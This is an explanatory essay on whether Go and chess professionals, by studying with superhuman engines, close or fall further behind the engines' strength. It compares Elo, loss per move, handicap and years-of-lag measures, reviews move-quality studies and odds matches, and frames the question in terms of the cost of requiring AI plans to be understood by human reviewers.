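# Whether human learning narrows the gap between experts and superhuman game engines

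## The question and four ways to measure the gap

Go and chess are two-player board games with no hidden information and no element of chance. Computer programs have overtaken the best human players at both. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Players call these programs engines, and an engine is superhuman if it reliably beats the best humans on even terms.

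Professionals kept playing after these defeats and began to study with the engines that had beaten them. This may have brought the best players closer to the engines. Or they may play better than anyone before them but be further behind, because the engines improved faster. Players would find it difficult to tell which has happened from their own improvement alone.

The difference matters outside games because a proposed safety rule would let an AI system (the planner) act only on plans that the people judging them beforehand (the reviewers) understand. Such a rule gives up whatever the planner could achieve only with plans nobody can follow. The size of this loss, called the legibility cost, depends partly on whether reviewers can learn enough from the planner to stay close to its level. The loss might be small if teaching keeps them close, but it grows each year if the planner pulls away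 regardless. Go and chess are among the few fields with clearly superhuman systems, highly motivated students and years of records. They are also easier to learn in than most fields, since the rules are fixed and everyone agrees who won.

Judging whether the gap has narrowed requires choosing a way to measure it. Four measures are in use or easy to construct, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same games.

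### Engines, and how experts study with them

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The game ends with a margin in points. A chess game ends only in a win, a loss or a draw, so some measures are harder to apply to chess.

A modern engine combines a neural network with search. The network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training, in KataGo's case mostly on games it plays against itself. It takes a position as input and outputs an estimate of how good that position is for each side and, in Go engines, a list of moves worth trying. Search then examines possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. It evaluates the positions at the end of these sequences and works back from them, assuming that each side chooses what is best for itself.

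The number of possible continuations grows so fast that no engine can examine them all. According to the FAQ for Stockfish, a free chess engine, a complete search would stall at a depth of perhaps eight to ten half-moves, even at millions of positions per second. Stockfish therefore discards most branches early and follows a few much further. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considers on average about 1.5 moves per turn, out of the 20 to 40 that the rules usually allow. KataGo, an open-source Go engine that David Wu first released in 2019, searches fewer positions than Stockfish but evaluates them with a larger neural network.

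Students particularly value KataGo's estimate of the lead in points, because people judge Go positions in points. Earlier Go engines displayed only a chance of winning. In an August 2026 interview with Lantz, the Go teacher Nate Morse described how a strong amateur uses the estimate. Morse starts with a theory, for example that a certain move order should be half a point better, and plays it out on the engine. If the estimate drops by three points instead, the theory needs revising, and Morse tries to work out why. Morse thinks reading the engine's answer first spoils the exercise, because the player then never forms a question.

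The engine supplies moves and numbers, and the student has to find the reasons. Professionals also study this way. South Korea's national team trains with KataGo, and Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*, a profile of the world's top-ranked player, connects his controlled, steady style with his use of AI. Morse does not know professional training from the inside, but his tentative impression is that top players now memorise fewer long opening sequences and take general principles from the engines more often.

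### Elo ratings

The Elo rating, named after the chess master and physicist Arpad Elo, is a number whose difference between two players predicts the share of points each will score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If D is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's, the stronger player's expected share is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating difference D | Stronger player's expected share | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
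|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 24 |
| 400 | 91% | 9 |
| 800 | 99% | 1 |

Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two scores by ten. Solving the formula for the rating difference gives D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)). Rating bodies such as FIDE, the international chess federation, use this form to convert scores into rating differences.

Elo is an attractive measure of the gap because it is based on game results. Its main weakness is that a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. Adding 1,000 points to every rating on a list would leave every prediction unchanged, so the level of the list is arbitrary. Two lists can therefore be compared only if enough games connect them, and few serious games connect humans with engines.

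Subtracting a rating on one Go list from a rating on another can give a badly wrong gap. Go Ratings, a public list of professional players, had Shin Jin-seo at 3863 in May 2024. On KataGo's own list, where networks earn ratings against other networks, the strongest network stood near 13,227 at the time of a forum discussion involving Wu, who posts as lightvector (lightvector and ez4u, *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*). With a difference of more than 9,300 points, the formula would give the best human roughly one point in 10²³ games, a prediction that no set of games could support.

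Chess has the same problem on a smaller scale. Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on one list of fast games and 3600 on a list of slower ones, and a forum user concluded that one list must be wrong. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, replied that the lists covered two unconnected pools, and that each correctly showed the relative strength of the engines in its own pool. The older version 15.1 had passed 4000 on some other lists. Computer Chess Index (2026) tried to link two rating scales by running the same engines in its own controlled matches and as bots on the public server Lichess. The engines' ratings differed by hundreds of points between the two, and the index warns against comparing the scales directly.

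The missing games would be hard to arrange, because at a rating difference of 800 a human would need to play hundreds of them to score a handful of points. The Stockfish developers call rating their engine on a human scale an almost impossible task for this reason. Draws cause a different problem in games between engines. In the developers' example, one engine beats another convincingly, with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, but its score is only 58.5%, which corresponds to about 60 Elo points. If the organisers choose opening positions that favour one side, there are fewer draws and the Elo difference between the same two engines increases.

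### Loss per move

The second measure ignores who won and grades the moves. An analyst picks one engine as the reference engine and compares its estimate for the best available move with its estimate for the move that the player chose. Averaged over the n moves a player made,

L = (1/n) × Σ (value of best move − value of played move)

with values in points or in chance of winning. The gap is the human's L minus the engine's L. In Go, the gap in points times the number of moves each side makes should come to roughly the margin of a game between them.

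Morse said that at Shin's level a one-point mistake almost counts as severe, while slips of 0.1 or 0.2 points are common and hard to trace to any particular misunderstanding. But these slips add up, and a player who loses 0.1 points on each of 120 moves ends up 12 points worse off without making a move that a commentator would criticise.

This measure gets far more information from each game than Elo does, and it can compare players who never met, including players who have died. Neubauer (2024) tested a related idea in Go by comparing a conventional rating based on wins and losses with a neural network that estimates a player's strength from their moves. The network needed significantly fewer games to reach an accurate rating.

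The main weakness is that the reference engine is not a perfect player. Where its estimate is wrong, the analysis counts a good move as a loss or misses a bad one. Perfect answers exist only for special positions. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) tested KataGo against optimal play on endgame puzzles with a structure that an exact solver can handle. No such solver exists for the opening and the middle game. In commentaries on his own games, Shin has pointed to moves KataGo recommends that he considers mistakes.

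The reference engine's errors also probably favour some players over others. A related engine will share many of those errors and so look closer to perfect than it is. A person who has memorised the openings the reference engine rates highest will also do well for the first thirty moves, however they play afterwards.

The reference must at least stay the same for all periods. KataGo's volunteers added strong new networks in March and April 2026, and grading old games with one network and new games with another would mix changes in how people play with changes in the network. Stockfish has even changed its unit of evaluation. A score of 1.0 used to mean an advantage of about one pawn and now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent.

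Another choice is whether to measure the gap in points or in winning chances. In *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, an online collection of KataGo's estimates, a swing of 5 points in Black's favour from a nearly level start raises Black's winning chance from about 49% to 76%. When Black is already 12.4 points ahead, another 6 points raise it only from 95.3% to 98.2%. A player with a comfortable lead may give up two points to make the position simpler, which is often sensible. This counts as an error in points but barely changes the winning chance. For the same reason, measuring by winning chances can miss real mistakes once a game is nearly decided.

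### Handicaps and komi

Go players measure a difference in strength by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the match even. Engines received the stones when they were the weaker side. The engine Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone head start in 2012, and Kobayashi Koichi with three stones in March 2016. Now the human player receives the stones. Shin Jin-seo received two in a match against KataGo in July 2026.

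Converting stones into points starts with komi, the points White receives because Black moves first. Komi is usually 6.5 points in Japan and Korea and 7.5 in China, and the half point prevents ties. Between perfect players, a fair komi would be a whole number. Nordic Go Dojo's *Is ‘fair’ komi necessarily an integer?* puts it at probably 7 points under Chinese rules and 6 or 7 under Japanese rules, largely on evidence from engines.

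In *Table*, the Go blogger antti (2020) derives the value of a move from komi. If Black passes on the first turn of an even game with a komi of 6.5, White moves first, so Black should now receive the 6.5 points to make the game fair. Because White has them instead, Black is 13 points worse off than in a fair game. Passing lost Black those 13 points, so one early move is worth twice the komi.

In a two-stone game Black places two stones before White plays at all. It is tempting to count this as two moves' advantage, but Black would have had the first move anyway:

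- Moving first without paying komi is worth 6.5 points, or half a move.
- The additional stone is worth a full move, 13 points.
- Together they make 19.5 points, or one and a half moves. White normally keeps half a point of komi to prevent a tie, which leaves 19.

KataGo's own estimate for this starting position is slightly lower. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* lists Black as 18.4 points ahead, with a 98.2% chance of winning. Morse gave 18 to 18.5 points. Reports on the 2026 match also vary. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts Black's starting lead at 18.5 points, while 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts it at about 17. antti's table originally listed 17.9 points, from KataGo's estimate of the lead. When antti instead searched for the komi at which KataGo rated the game as even, the result was 21.5. About 18 points is therefore a reasonable figure for two stones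 with half a point of komi, but it is an engine's estimate and could be off by a few points.

Handicaps in stones do not add up neatly. Suppose A and B are even at a handicap of "one stone", which by tradition means only that White gets no komi, and B and C are even at the same handicap. The two differences sum to 13 points, but a two-stone game between A and C would give C 19.5. Measuring in points avoids this problem, and komi can also set handicaps that fall between one stone and the next. Morse, for example, practises against KataGo from a normal start with 35 points of komi in his favour.

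A handicap is especially useful because it can measure the gap when the weaker player would lose every game on equal terms. The size of the gap is the head start that player needs to win about half the games.

The main weakness of measuring the gap by handicap is that a handicap game is a different contest from an even one. The player with the lead wants a quiet game and can give up part of the lead to get one, so the result depends heavily on skill at protecting an advantage. The engine may also not be set up to play from behind. KataGo has a mode for giving handicaps, based on training games in which one side could search further ahead than the other. In this mode it plays complicated moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer wrongly. With the mode off, it may need to give fewer stones for an even match. In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without a piece, so the handicap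 cannot be adjusted finely.

### The lag in years

The fourth measure asks how long ago engines stood where the best human stands now. Let the frontier be the strength of the best engine at a given date. If the best human at time t is as strong as the frontier was at an earlier time s, then

lag = t − s

For instance, if the best player of 2026 would split a match with the best engine of early 2017, the lag is about nine years. People who know nothing about Go can understand this unit, and it also works in fields without points or stones.

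The main weakness of measuring the gap as a lag in years is that engines improve unevenly, so a year is not a fixed amount of skill. According to DeepMind, the version of AlphaGo that played online at the end of December 2016 was three stones stronger than the one that beat Lee Sedol in March. A human who gained those three stones would have reduced the lag by less than ten months. In a period when engines improved slowly, a much smaller gain could reduce it by several years. The lag also grows by a year every year when neither humans nor engines improve.

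The gap is also hard to measure in practice. DeepMind never released AlphaGo for others to play against. If an old engine is still available, the tester must choose between running it on a computer from its own time and running it on a modern one, where it will search further and play better than it did originally.

### An invented example in which the measures disagree

As a made-up example, suppose the best human and the best engine play a long series of even Go games in 2021 and another in 2026. In 2021 the engine wins by 10 points on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the margins vary) of 8 points. By 2026 the average margin has fallen to 9 points and the standard deviation to 5. Perhaps both sides now avoid large fights, where one group of stones can decide the game.

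If the margins follow a normal distribution, the engine's chance of winning is Φ(average / standard deviation), where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. This gives Φ(10/8) = Φ(1.25), or about 89%, for 2021 and Φ(9/5) = Φ(1.8), or about 96%, for 2026. We convert these chances into rating differences by inverting the Elo formula. For the loss per move, we assume that each side makes 120 moves. For the lag, we assume that the human of 2021 was as strong as the best engine of 2016, and the human of 2026 as strong as the best engine of 2017.

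| Invented figures | 2021 | 2026 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine's chance of winning | 89% | 96% | wider |
| Elo difference | about 370 | about 570 | wider |
| Difference in loss per move | 0.083 points | 0.075 points | narrower |
| Head start for an even match | 10 points | 9 points | narrower |
| Lag | 5 years | 9 years | wider |

All of these figures are correct. Compared with five years earlier, the human loses less per move relative to the engine and would need a smaller head start. But the human now wins fewer than four games in a hundred, down from about eleven. The earlier wins came from wild games in which the margin fell far from its average, and steadier play removed most of those games. The Elo gap depends on the average margin divided by its spread, so it can grow while the average margin shrinks.

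The most relevant measure depends on the use. For judging whether a human could still beat an engine, it is the winning chance. For the safety rule, it is something closer to points, because the rule lowers plan quality by the gap between the best plan and the best plan a reviewer can follow. Deferring to reviewers therefore sacrifices less quality when a planner wins more consistently but by a smaller margin.

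## The case that learning from engines narrows the gap

The case for a narrowing gap rests mainly on the loss per move. By this measure, professional Go players' opening play hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, even though they studied the game for a living. Then engines stronger than any human appeared, and within a few years the professionals' moves came much closer to the moves the engines rated best. Tournament rules forbid players to consult an engine during a game, so the improvement had to come from what they had learned beforehand. On this view, professionals before 2016 had no stronger player to learn from, and now that they can learn from engines, they can keep catching up.

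An early example was Fan Hui, the European champion, who lost a private five-game series to AlphaGo some months before it played Lee Sedol. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, Fan's world ranking rose steeply afterwards. One player's ranking can rise for many reasons, but two research groups have since looked for the same effect among professional players in general.

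### Professional moves from 1950 to 2021

In the longest series, published in 2023 as *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues graded more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The series starts in 1950 because the modern rules of Go date from that year, and it covers only the first 60 moves of each game, or 30 per player.

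KataGo was the reference engine for the whole period, and the researchers simulated 10,000 game patterns for each decision, or 58 billion in total. Their score, the Decision Quality Index (DQI), is the loss per move in winning chances, subtracted from 100%:

DQI = 100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's move gives 49%, the DQI is 97%. When the index rises by one point, players give up one percentage point less in win probability per move.

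Shin and colleagues took each player's median index score for each year, then estimated an effect for every year while allowing each player a personal baseline. The yearly effects stayed almost flat for 66 years and climbed after 2016 and 2017. In the first ten moves, however, quality rose slightly in the 1980s and then fell again. Players may have found better openings, failed to appreciate them and gone back to worse ones.

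The evidence that professionals improved suddenly after 2016 is better than the evidence that they had made no progress before then. Because the model compares players with their own earlier results, the rise after 2016 cannot come merely from strong newcomers replacing weaker veterans. But these personal baselines could also hide slow progress between generations. If each generation started out a little stronger than the last and then stayed at that level, the baselines would absorb the difference and the yearly effects would look flat.

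A regression on all the moves gives the size of the change and treats novel moves separately. A move counts as novel if it is the first in its game to create a sequence that no earlier game in the database contains, so a game has only one. All other moves count as ordinary, including those that follow the novel one. After adjusting for the player and the move number, the researchers obtained coefficients of 0.598 for moves after the arrival of superhuman engines, −0.608 for novel moves, and 0.515 for the interaction, which applies to moves that are both. Adding them up gives the quality of each kind of move, in percentage points of winning chance relative to an ordinary move before the engines:

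| | Before superhuman engines | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel move | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |

Nearly all of the measured progress towards KataGo came from ordinary moves, which improved by about 0.6 points. Novel moves improved more, going from 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones to only 0.09 points worse, so professionals lose much less than they once did by trying something new in the opening. But only about one move in sixty is novel in this sense, although the study's title emphasises novelty. The extra improvement of these moves therefore adds less than 0.01 points to the average, unless a good new idea also improves the moves that follow it.

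Memorising the engines' favourite sequences does not seem to fully explain this improvement. When the researchers excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. Quality also rose in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had departed from every recorded sequence by move 21. It rose, too, in replies to an opponent who had just deviated from KataGo's preferred line.

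Memory may still explain part of the improvement. A player who remembers a different engine's top choice may well be playing KataGo's second or third choice, and such moves would pass the test. Go experts also disagree about whether professionals learn principles from the engines. Morse had the impression that professionals now do so more often. In the forum post *AI is rewiring how the world’s best Go players think*, Graham quotes Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, who says that top players have not yet been able to deduce the principles behind the engines' moves.

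### The release of the first open engine

After AlphaGo's victories, professionals could study its games but had no engine to consult. In February 2017, an update made Leela, a program by Gian-Carlo Pascutto, the first publicly available engine stronger than the best humans. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compared professional play before and after this release. The *Strategic Management Journal* published the final version in 2025.

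They graded 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals, taking the first 30 moves from each of 24,973 games played between 2015 and 2019. Their reference engine was a May 2020 version of Leela Zero, Leela's successor. For each player in each game, they averaged the loss in winning chance over the player's fifteen moves.

Before the release, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, an improvement of about 30%. This figure is an average over almost three years in which players kept getting better. When Choi and colleagues allowed for a trend, they found that move quality rose by only 0.007 points per quarter before the release and by an additional 0.116 points per quarter after it. They estimated that the improvement had reached about 1.3 points by the end of 2019, roughly half of the original loss.

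Large errors became rarer. The number of moves that lost ten or more percentage points fell by 33.7%, and the biggest single drop in a game shrank by 21.9%. Players also chose the engine's top move more often, though this measure is cruder because a different move may be almost as good. It is also hard to compare across studies. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, agrees with AI just over 37% of the time, while Shin and colleagues found 40% for all professionals since 1950. The lower figure surely doesn't mean that he is worse than the average professional of the past. The 40% covers only the first 60 moves, where agreement may be easier.

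These percentages are easier to judge in points on the board. By KataGo's estimates, one point near the start of a game is worth about 5.4 percentage points of winning chance. At that rate, professionals before 2017 gave up about 7 points to the engine in their first fifteen moves and later recovered about 2 of them. The improvement Shin and colleagues measured comes to a little over 3 points in a player's first thirty moves. Engines convert points into winning chances at different rates, so these figures are rough. A gain of 2 or 3 points is large for professionals but small compared with a two-stone handicap.

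Most of the gain came early in the game. Choi and colleagues examined this by comparing younger players with older ones, since the younger players improved more. Over the first 30 moves, the younger players' improvement was larger by 0.203 percentage points per move, but over the first 180 moves it was larger by only 0.050 points. The 180-move average includes the first 30 moves, which alone contribute 0.203 / 6, or 0.034 points. The remainder implies a difference of about 0.02 points per move between moves 31 and 180, about a tenth of the difference over the first 30.

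Choi and colleagues think that players learn most in the opening because the position is most uncertain there. An earlier draft, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), adds a simpler explanation. A professional who plays 100 games against an engine sees similar openings 100 times, but sees a given later position only once.

### Whether the engines caused the improvement

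Both studies compare play before and after a date, and something else may have changed around the same time. Neither has a group of players who went without engines, but Choi and colleagues can compare players who probably used engines to different degrees.

One such comparison is between countries. AlphaGo played its best-known matches in South Korea and China and none in Japan. On a scale where Chinese search interest in AlphaGo is 100, South Korea scored 92 and Japan 4. In the 2021 draft, the move quality of Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 percentage points more than that of Japanese players, with no sign of this divergence before Leela's release. Another cause, such as more online practice, could explain this only if it began helping Chinese and South Korean players more than Japanese players at about the time Leela was released.

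The engine's strength also seems to matter. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of a new version of Crazy Stone, an older program far below professional level. They also cite a chess study by Gaessler and Piezunka, which used the fact that chess computers became available to Western European players from 1977 but to Soviet players only from 1989. The computers of that era were weaker than the best humans, and only players who were weaker than the computers benefited. Both results fit the idea that experts learn from an engine when it plays better than they do. The best Go engines have played better than every professional since 2017.

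More recent work shows that professional Go had begun to change before 2016. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call strategic tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is higher when the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend more strongly on each other. To estimate it, they placed extra stones at random and checked how KataGo's forecast of who would control each area changed. Tension was fairly stable until 2007, increased after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. Leela Zero's games have only slightly more tension than today's professional games.

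This supports the view that professionals have moved towards the engines, and it extends the record by five years. But the change began in 2008, eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, when the available programs were still much weaker than professionals. Cerioli and colleagues point to early engines such as Crazy Stone, although the timing alone cannot rule out other causes. Tension also measures style rather than strength. Beginners' games have far more of it than professional games, because beginners start many small fights that they fail to resolve. Professionals could therefore have changed their style without playing any better, which would be consistent with the flat DQI up to 2016.

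In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analyzed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI had caused only a modest, short-lived disruption in the distribution of opening moves. This seems to contradict the surge in novelty that Shin and colleagues reported, but Beheim's analysis focuses on the first two moves, where players have few sensible options. Professionals can play the same first two moves as they did in 2015 and still play moves 10 to 50 much better.

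### The middle game and endgame

Professional games since 2016 last about 219 moves on average. Shin and colleagues graded the first 60 moves, roughly a quarter of a typical game, and the main results of Choi and colleagues cover about a seventh. Shin and colleagues chose their cutoff because *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) had found that learning from AI was concentrated in the early game. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, but they cannot generalize their result to the whole game.

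Cerioli and colleagues measured error rates in later stages by comparing 200 professional games since 2016 with 200 games from computer tournaments. They counted a move as an error if it lost at least 3 points by KataGo's estimate, and they followed each game only as long as both sides had at least a 10% chance of winning. In these positions the engines erred on 2.1% of moves and the professionals on 4.4%. Without the cutoff, the rates were 21% for the engines and 5% for the professionals, because engines that are far ahead often give up points to play safe, and engines that are far behind keep trying hopeless invasions where a professional would resign.

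The professionals' errors were very unevenly distributed:

| Stage of the game | Share of professional moves that lose 3 points or more |
|---|---|
| Moves 1–40 | almost none |
| Moves 80–150 | about 5–10% |
| Moves 170–190 | nearly 15% |

Professionals may tire or run short of time late in the game, and the positions get more complicated. The engines' error rate stayed low throughout. Some of the engines were no stronger than amateurs, so comparing the humans with only the best engines would probably make the humans look worse. But KataGo may be biased toward programs with a similar design.

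These error rates limit how far the opening results support the claim that the gap is narrowing. Today's professionals rarely make large errors in the opening, where they have clearly learned from engines. They make most of their large errors later in the game, where the evidence of learning is much weaker. Cerioli and colleagues have no error rates for games before 2016, so their figures cannot show whether play in the middle game and endgame has improved as well.

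### A fixed mark and a moving frontier

Even a complete record of human improvement would not show whether the gap has narrowed. Both research groups grade every year's games with the same reference engine. This is the right way to measure how much humans have improved, but it does not account for how much the best engines have improved in the meantime.

The gap is the human's loss per move minus the engine's, and both change from year to year. Shin and colleagues and Choi and colleagues measure only the human losses, for professionals in general. When human losses fall, the gap narrows only if the engines' losses fall by less. In a hypothetical example, the best human's loss falls from 0.50 to 0.35 points per move over five years, while the best engine's falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The human has improved by 0.15 points per move against the fixed mark, but the gap has grown from 0.20 to 0.30.

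Ignoring improvements in engines is especially misleading for the years around 2017, just after AlphaGo's three-stone gain. Choi and colleagues graded games from 2015 with an engine from 2020, which was much further ahead of the professionals of 2015 than any engine of their own time. They report that professionals had closed 30% of the distance to that later engine, but the distance to the best engine of the day may have grown over the same years.

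A fixed reference engine also becomes less reliable once newer engines surpass it. A professional who learned a good move from a newer engine would seem to have got worse if the reference engine underrates that move. Researchers can avoid this by regrading all the old games with a more recent engine, but they need to keep doing so as engines improve.

Supporters of the narrowing view have a good reply to the objection that engines keep improving. No engine can play better than perfectly, so a player's distance from perfect play is an upper limit on the gap to any engine, present or future. When humans really improve, this limit falls, however much engines improve. If today's engines are already close to perfect, they have little room to improve, so human progress towards perfect play is almost the same as progress towards the best engines. The strength of this reply depends on how much better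 a perfect player would be than current engines, which the studies of human moves cannot measure.

Another doubt is whether the professionals became stronger or only more like the engines used to grade them, since many had trained with those engines, Leela Zero and KataGo. Games between humans provide the best answer. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that, across nearly a million moves from the first 150 of each game, the winners' average distance from the engine's choice was 3.43, against 3.88 for the losers. The difference per move is small, but it shows that playing closer to the engine is associated with beating other people. Choi and colleagues also found that younger players, whose move quality had improved more, won 58.5% of their games against older players after the release of Leela, up from 53.1% before it.

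Matches against current engines would measure the gap without a fixed benchmark. Lantz describes one that Shin Jin-seo won in 2026 with a two-stone head start, but showing a trend would require at least two comparable matches several years apart. To compare engines' progress with humans', researchers could also collect games that the best engines played in each year since 2016 and grade them with the same reference engine as the human games. Neither research group did this, so the fall in human losses is compatible with either a narrower or a wider gap.

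## The case that the gap keeps growing

People who think the gap keeps growing accept that professionals have improved, but argue that engines improve faster because their training and hardware can grow far beyond anything available to a person.

Engines practice far more than people can. The volunteers who train the Go engine KataGo have generated more than 106 million games since November 2020, about 408,000 of them in one recent week. A professional who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000. Engine gains also accumulate, since developers can reuse old training games for new networks, whereas every young professional has to learn the game from the beginning. Developers also use one engine to improve another. The Stockfish team trains its network on hundreds of billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine that, like KataGo, trains mostly on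 its own games.

Faster hardware makes an engine stronger without any training. KataGo's developers estimate that each doubling of speed adds 150 to 250 Elo points. Unless engines are already close to perfect play, all of this predicts that the gap will widen every year. The evidence for this comes mainly from engine ratings and from chess matches in which the engine starts without a piece.

### Go ratings since AlphaGo

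The fastest progress came right after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go entirely from games against itself, and it beat the 2016 version 100–0. The Elo formula gives an infinite difference for this score, so the exact gap can't be calculated. But if the older version had even a 3% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a gap of about 600 points, it would have had about a 95% chance of winning at least one of the hundred. The true gap was therefore probably more than 600 points.

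Professionals improved far less than AlphaGo. They had gained about 3 points in the opening by 2021, while AlphaGo gained three stones, or nearly 40 points, within 2016. The handicap between two versions of one program may exaggerate how much stronger the newer one is against other opponents. Even after a large discount for this, the gap clearly widened in 2016 and 2017.

The evidence for later years is harder to interpret. KataGo's public training run has produced 958 networks, and the newest is the strongest. In August 2026 the run switched to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The developers suspect that faults in the training still limit the transformers' strength, and they expect further gains from fixing those faults.

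One test from around the end of 2022 gives an idea of the size of such steps. A participant in the forum thread by lightvector and ez4u matched a new KataGo network against the strongest network of an older design, with 400 positions examined per move. The new network won 92.5–7.5, a difference of about 440 Elo points, give or take about 130. It also won all 100 games against Leela Zero, the engine Choi and colleagues used as their reference.

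KataGo's list of network ratings probably overstates the gains for an ordinary user. In its rating games, both networks examine the same number of positions rather than getting the same amount of time. Larger networks take longer to examine each position, so they effectively get more computing power. The developers also think the ratings may be mildly inflated because the networks play only each other.

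Researchers can sometimes place an engine on the human rating scale through a chain of matches. In *Adversarial policies in Go*, they trained a transformer-based Go engine, played it against KataGo, members of the public and professionals, and estimated its rating on the Go Ratings scale. At 32,768 positions per move, its estimated rating was 3877, close to Shin Jin-seo's 3863 in May 2024. This method works for an engine near the level of the best humans. Rating the strongest networks this way would take several more links, and each would add error.

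### Chess ratings since 2014

Stockfish's developers test every major version against the one before it:

| Version | Gain over the previous major version |
|---|---|
| Stockfish 16 (2023) | up to 50 Elo |
| Stockfish 17 (2024) | up to 46 Elo |
| Stockfish 18 (January 2026) | up to 46 Elo |
| Stockfish 19 (September 2026) | up to 44 Elo |

These gains total up to 186 points in less than five years. The best human rating, by contrast, has fallen. Magnus Carlsen of Norway reached 2882 in May 2014, the highest rating in FIDE's history, and still led the list in late 2025 with about 2840.

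The figures suggest that the gap widened by more than 200 points, but they come from separate pools of players. Carlsen's rating is lower than in 2014, but he could still be playing better if his human opponents also improved.

Stockfish's gains depend heavily on the test conditions. Its developers measured a gain of up to 46 points from version 17 to version 18, but the two versions scored 3800 and 3803 on the hobbyist list SCCT (2026), a difference smaller than the margin of error. The organiser attributed the small difference to the strong openings used in the test, in which the leading engines drew about 73% of their games.

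The ratings also do not show how much these gains matter against a human. Stockfish already wins nearly every game on even terms, and another 186 points would hardly change the score. In 2020 the Stockfish team estimated that version 11, on an ordinary four-core processor, would be an even match for the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game. Games in which the engine gives up a piece are better evidence, because they are actual results rather than an estimate.

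### Chess odds matches from 2020 to 2026

A chess time limit of 15+10 gives each player 15 minutes for the game plus 10 seconds for every move. Games with one minute per player are called bullet, those with three to five minutes blitz, those with ten minutes or more rapid, and those with an hour or more classical. FIDE's highest titles are grandmaster, international master and FIDE master, which roughly correspond to ratings of 2500, 2400 and 2300.

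The table lists the most informative matches. From March 2024 onward, the engine was always a version of Leela, and the time limit applied to the human. In most of these games, Leela moved within a second or two, however long its opponent thought.

| Date | Human side | Engine's missing piece | Time limit | Human score – engine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | knight | 15+10 | 5–1 |
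| March 2024 | David Navara | knight | 5+3 to 3+1 | 7–3 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | knight | 3+2 to 10+5 | 4.5–9.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | knight | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | knight | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | rook | 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
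| November 2025 | players averaging 2166 | rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | queen, for the human's knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

Smerdon, a semi-retired Australian grandmaster, played Komodo, the 2019 computer world champion, in the first formal rapid match on record in which a grandmaster started a knight ahead. As Doggers reported in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*, about three quarters of the predictions before the match favoured the computer. Smerdon lost the first game after an early blunder and won the other five, usually by exchanging pieces until the extra knight decided the endgame. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and one of Komodo's developers, concluded that a full knight was too much to give a grandmaster at this speed.

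Kaufman later joined a volunteer project, started around the end of 2023, that put versions of Leela on Lichess to play at odds. The knight-odds version is called LeelaKnightOdds. At first the volunteers used an ordinary Leela network with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play riskier moves, as if its opponent were weaker.

In March 2024 this version lost to Navara, a Czech grandmaster with a rating of 2688. According to Sadler's *GM David Navara* (2024), Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games by hand and settled on a few principles, such as keeping his king safe, exchanging queens and avoiding complications. He won the first two games at 5+3 so easily that he shortened the time limit to give Leela better chances. Both of his losses came in the faster games.

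The volunteers then trained a network specifically for odds games, and the results changed within months. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the network beat Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses, at the same odds and time limit as in Smerdon's match. The match was unofficial, and according to one later account, Lenderman began to play too fast after ten games. In December the network beat Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's.

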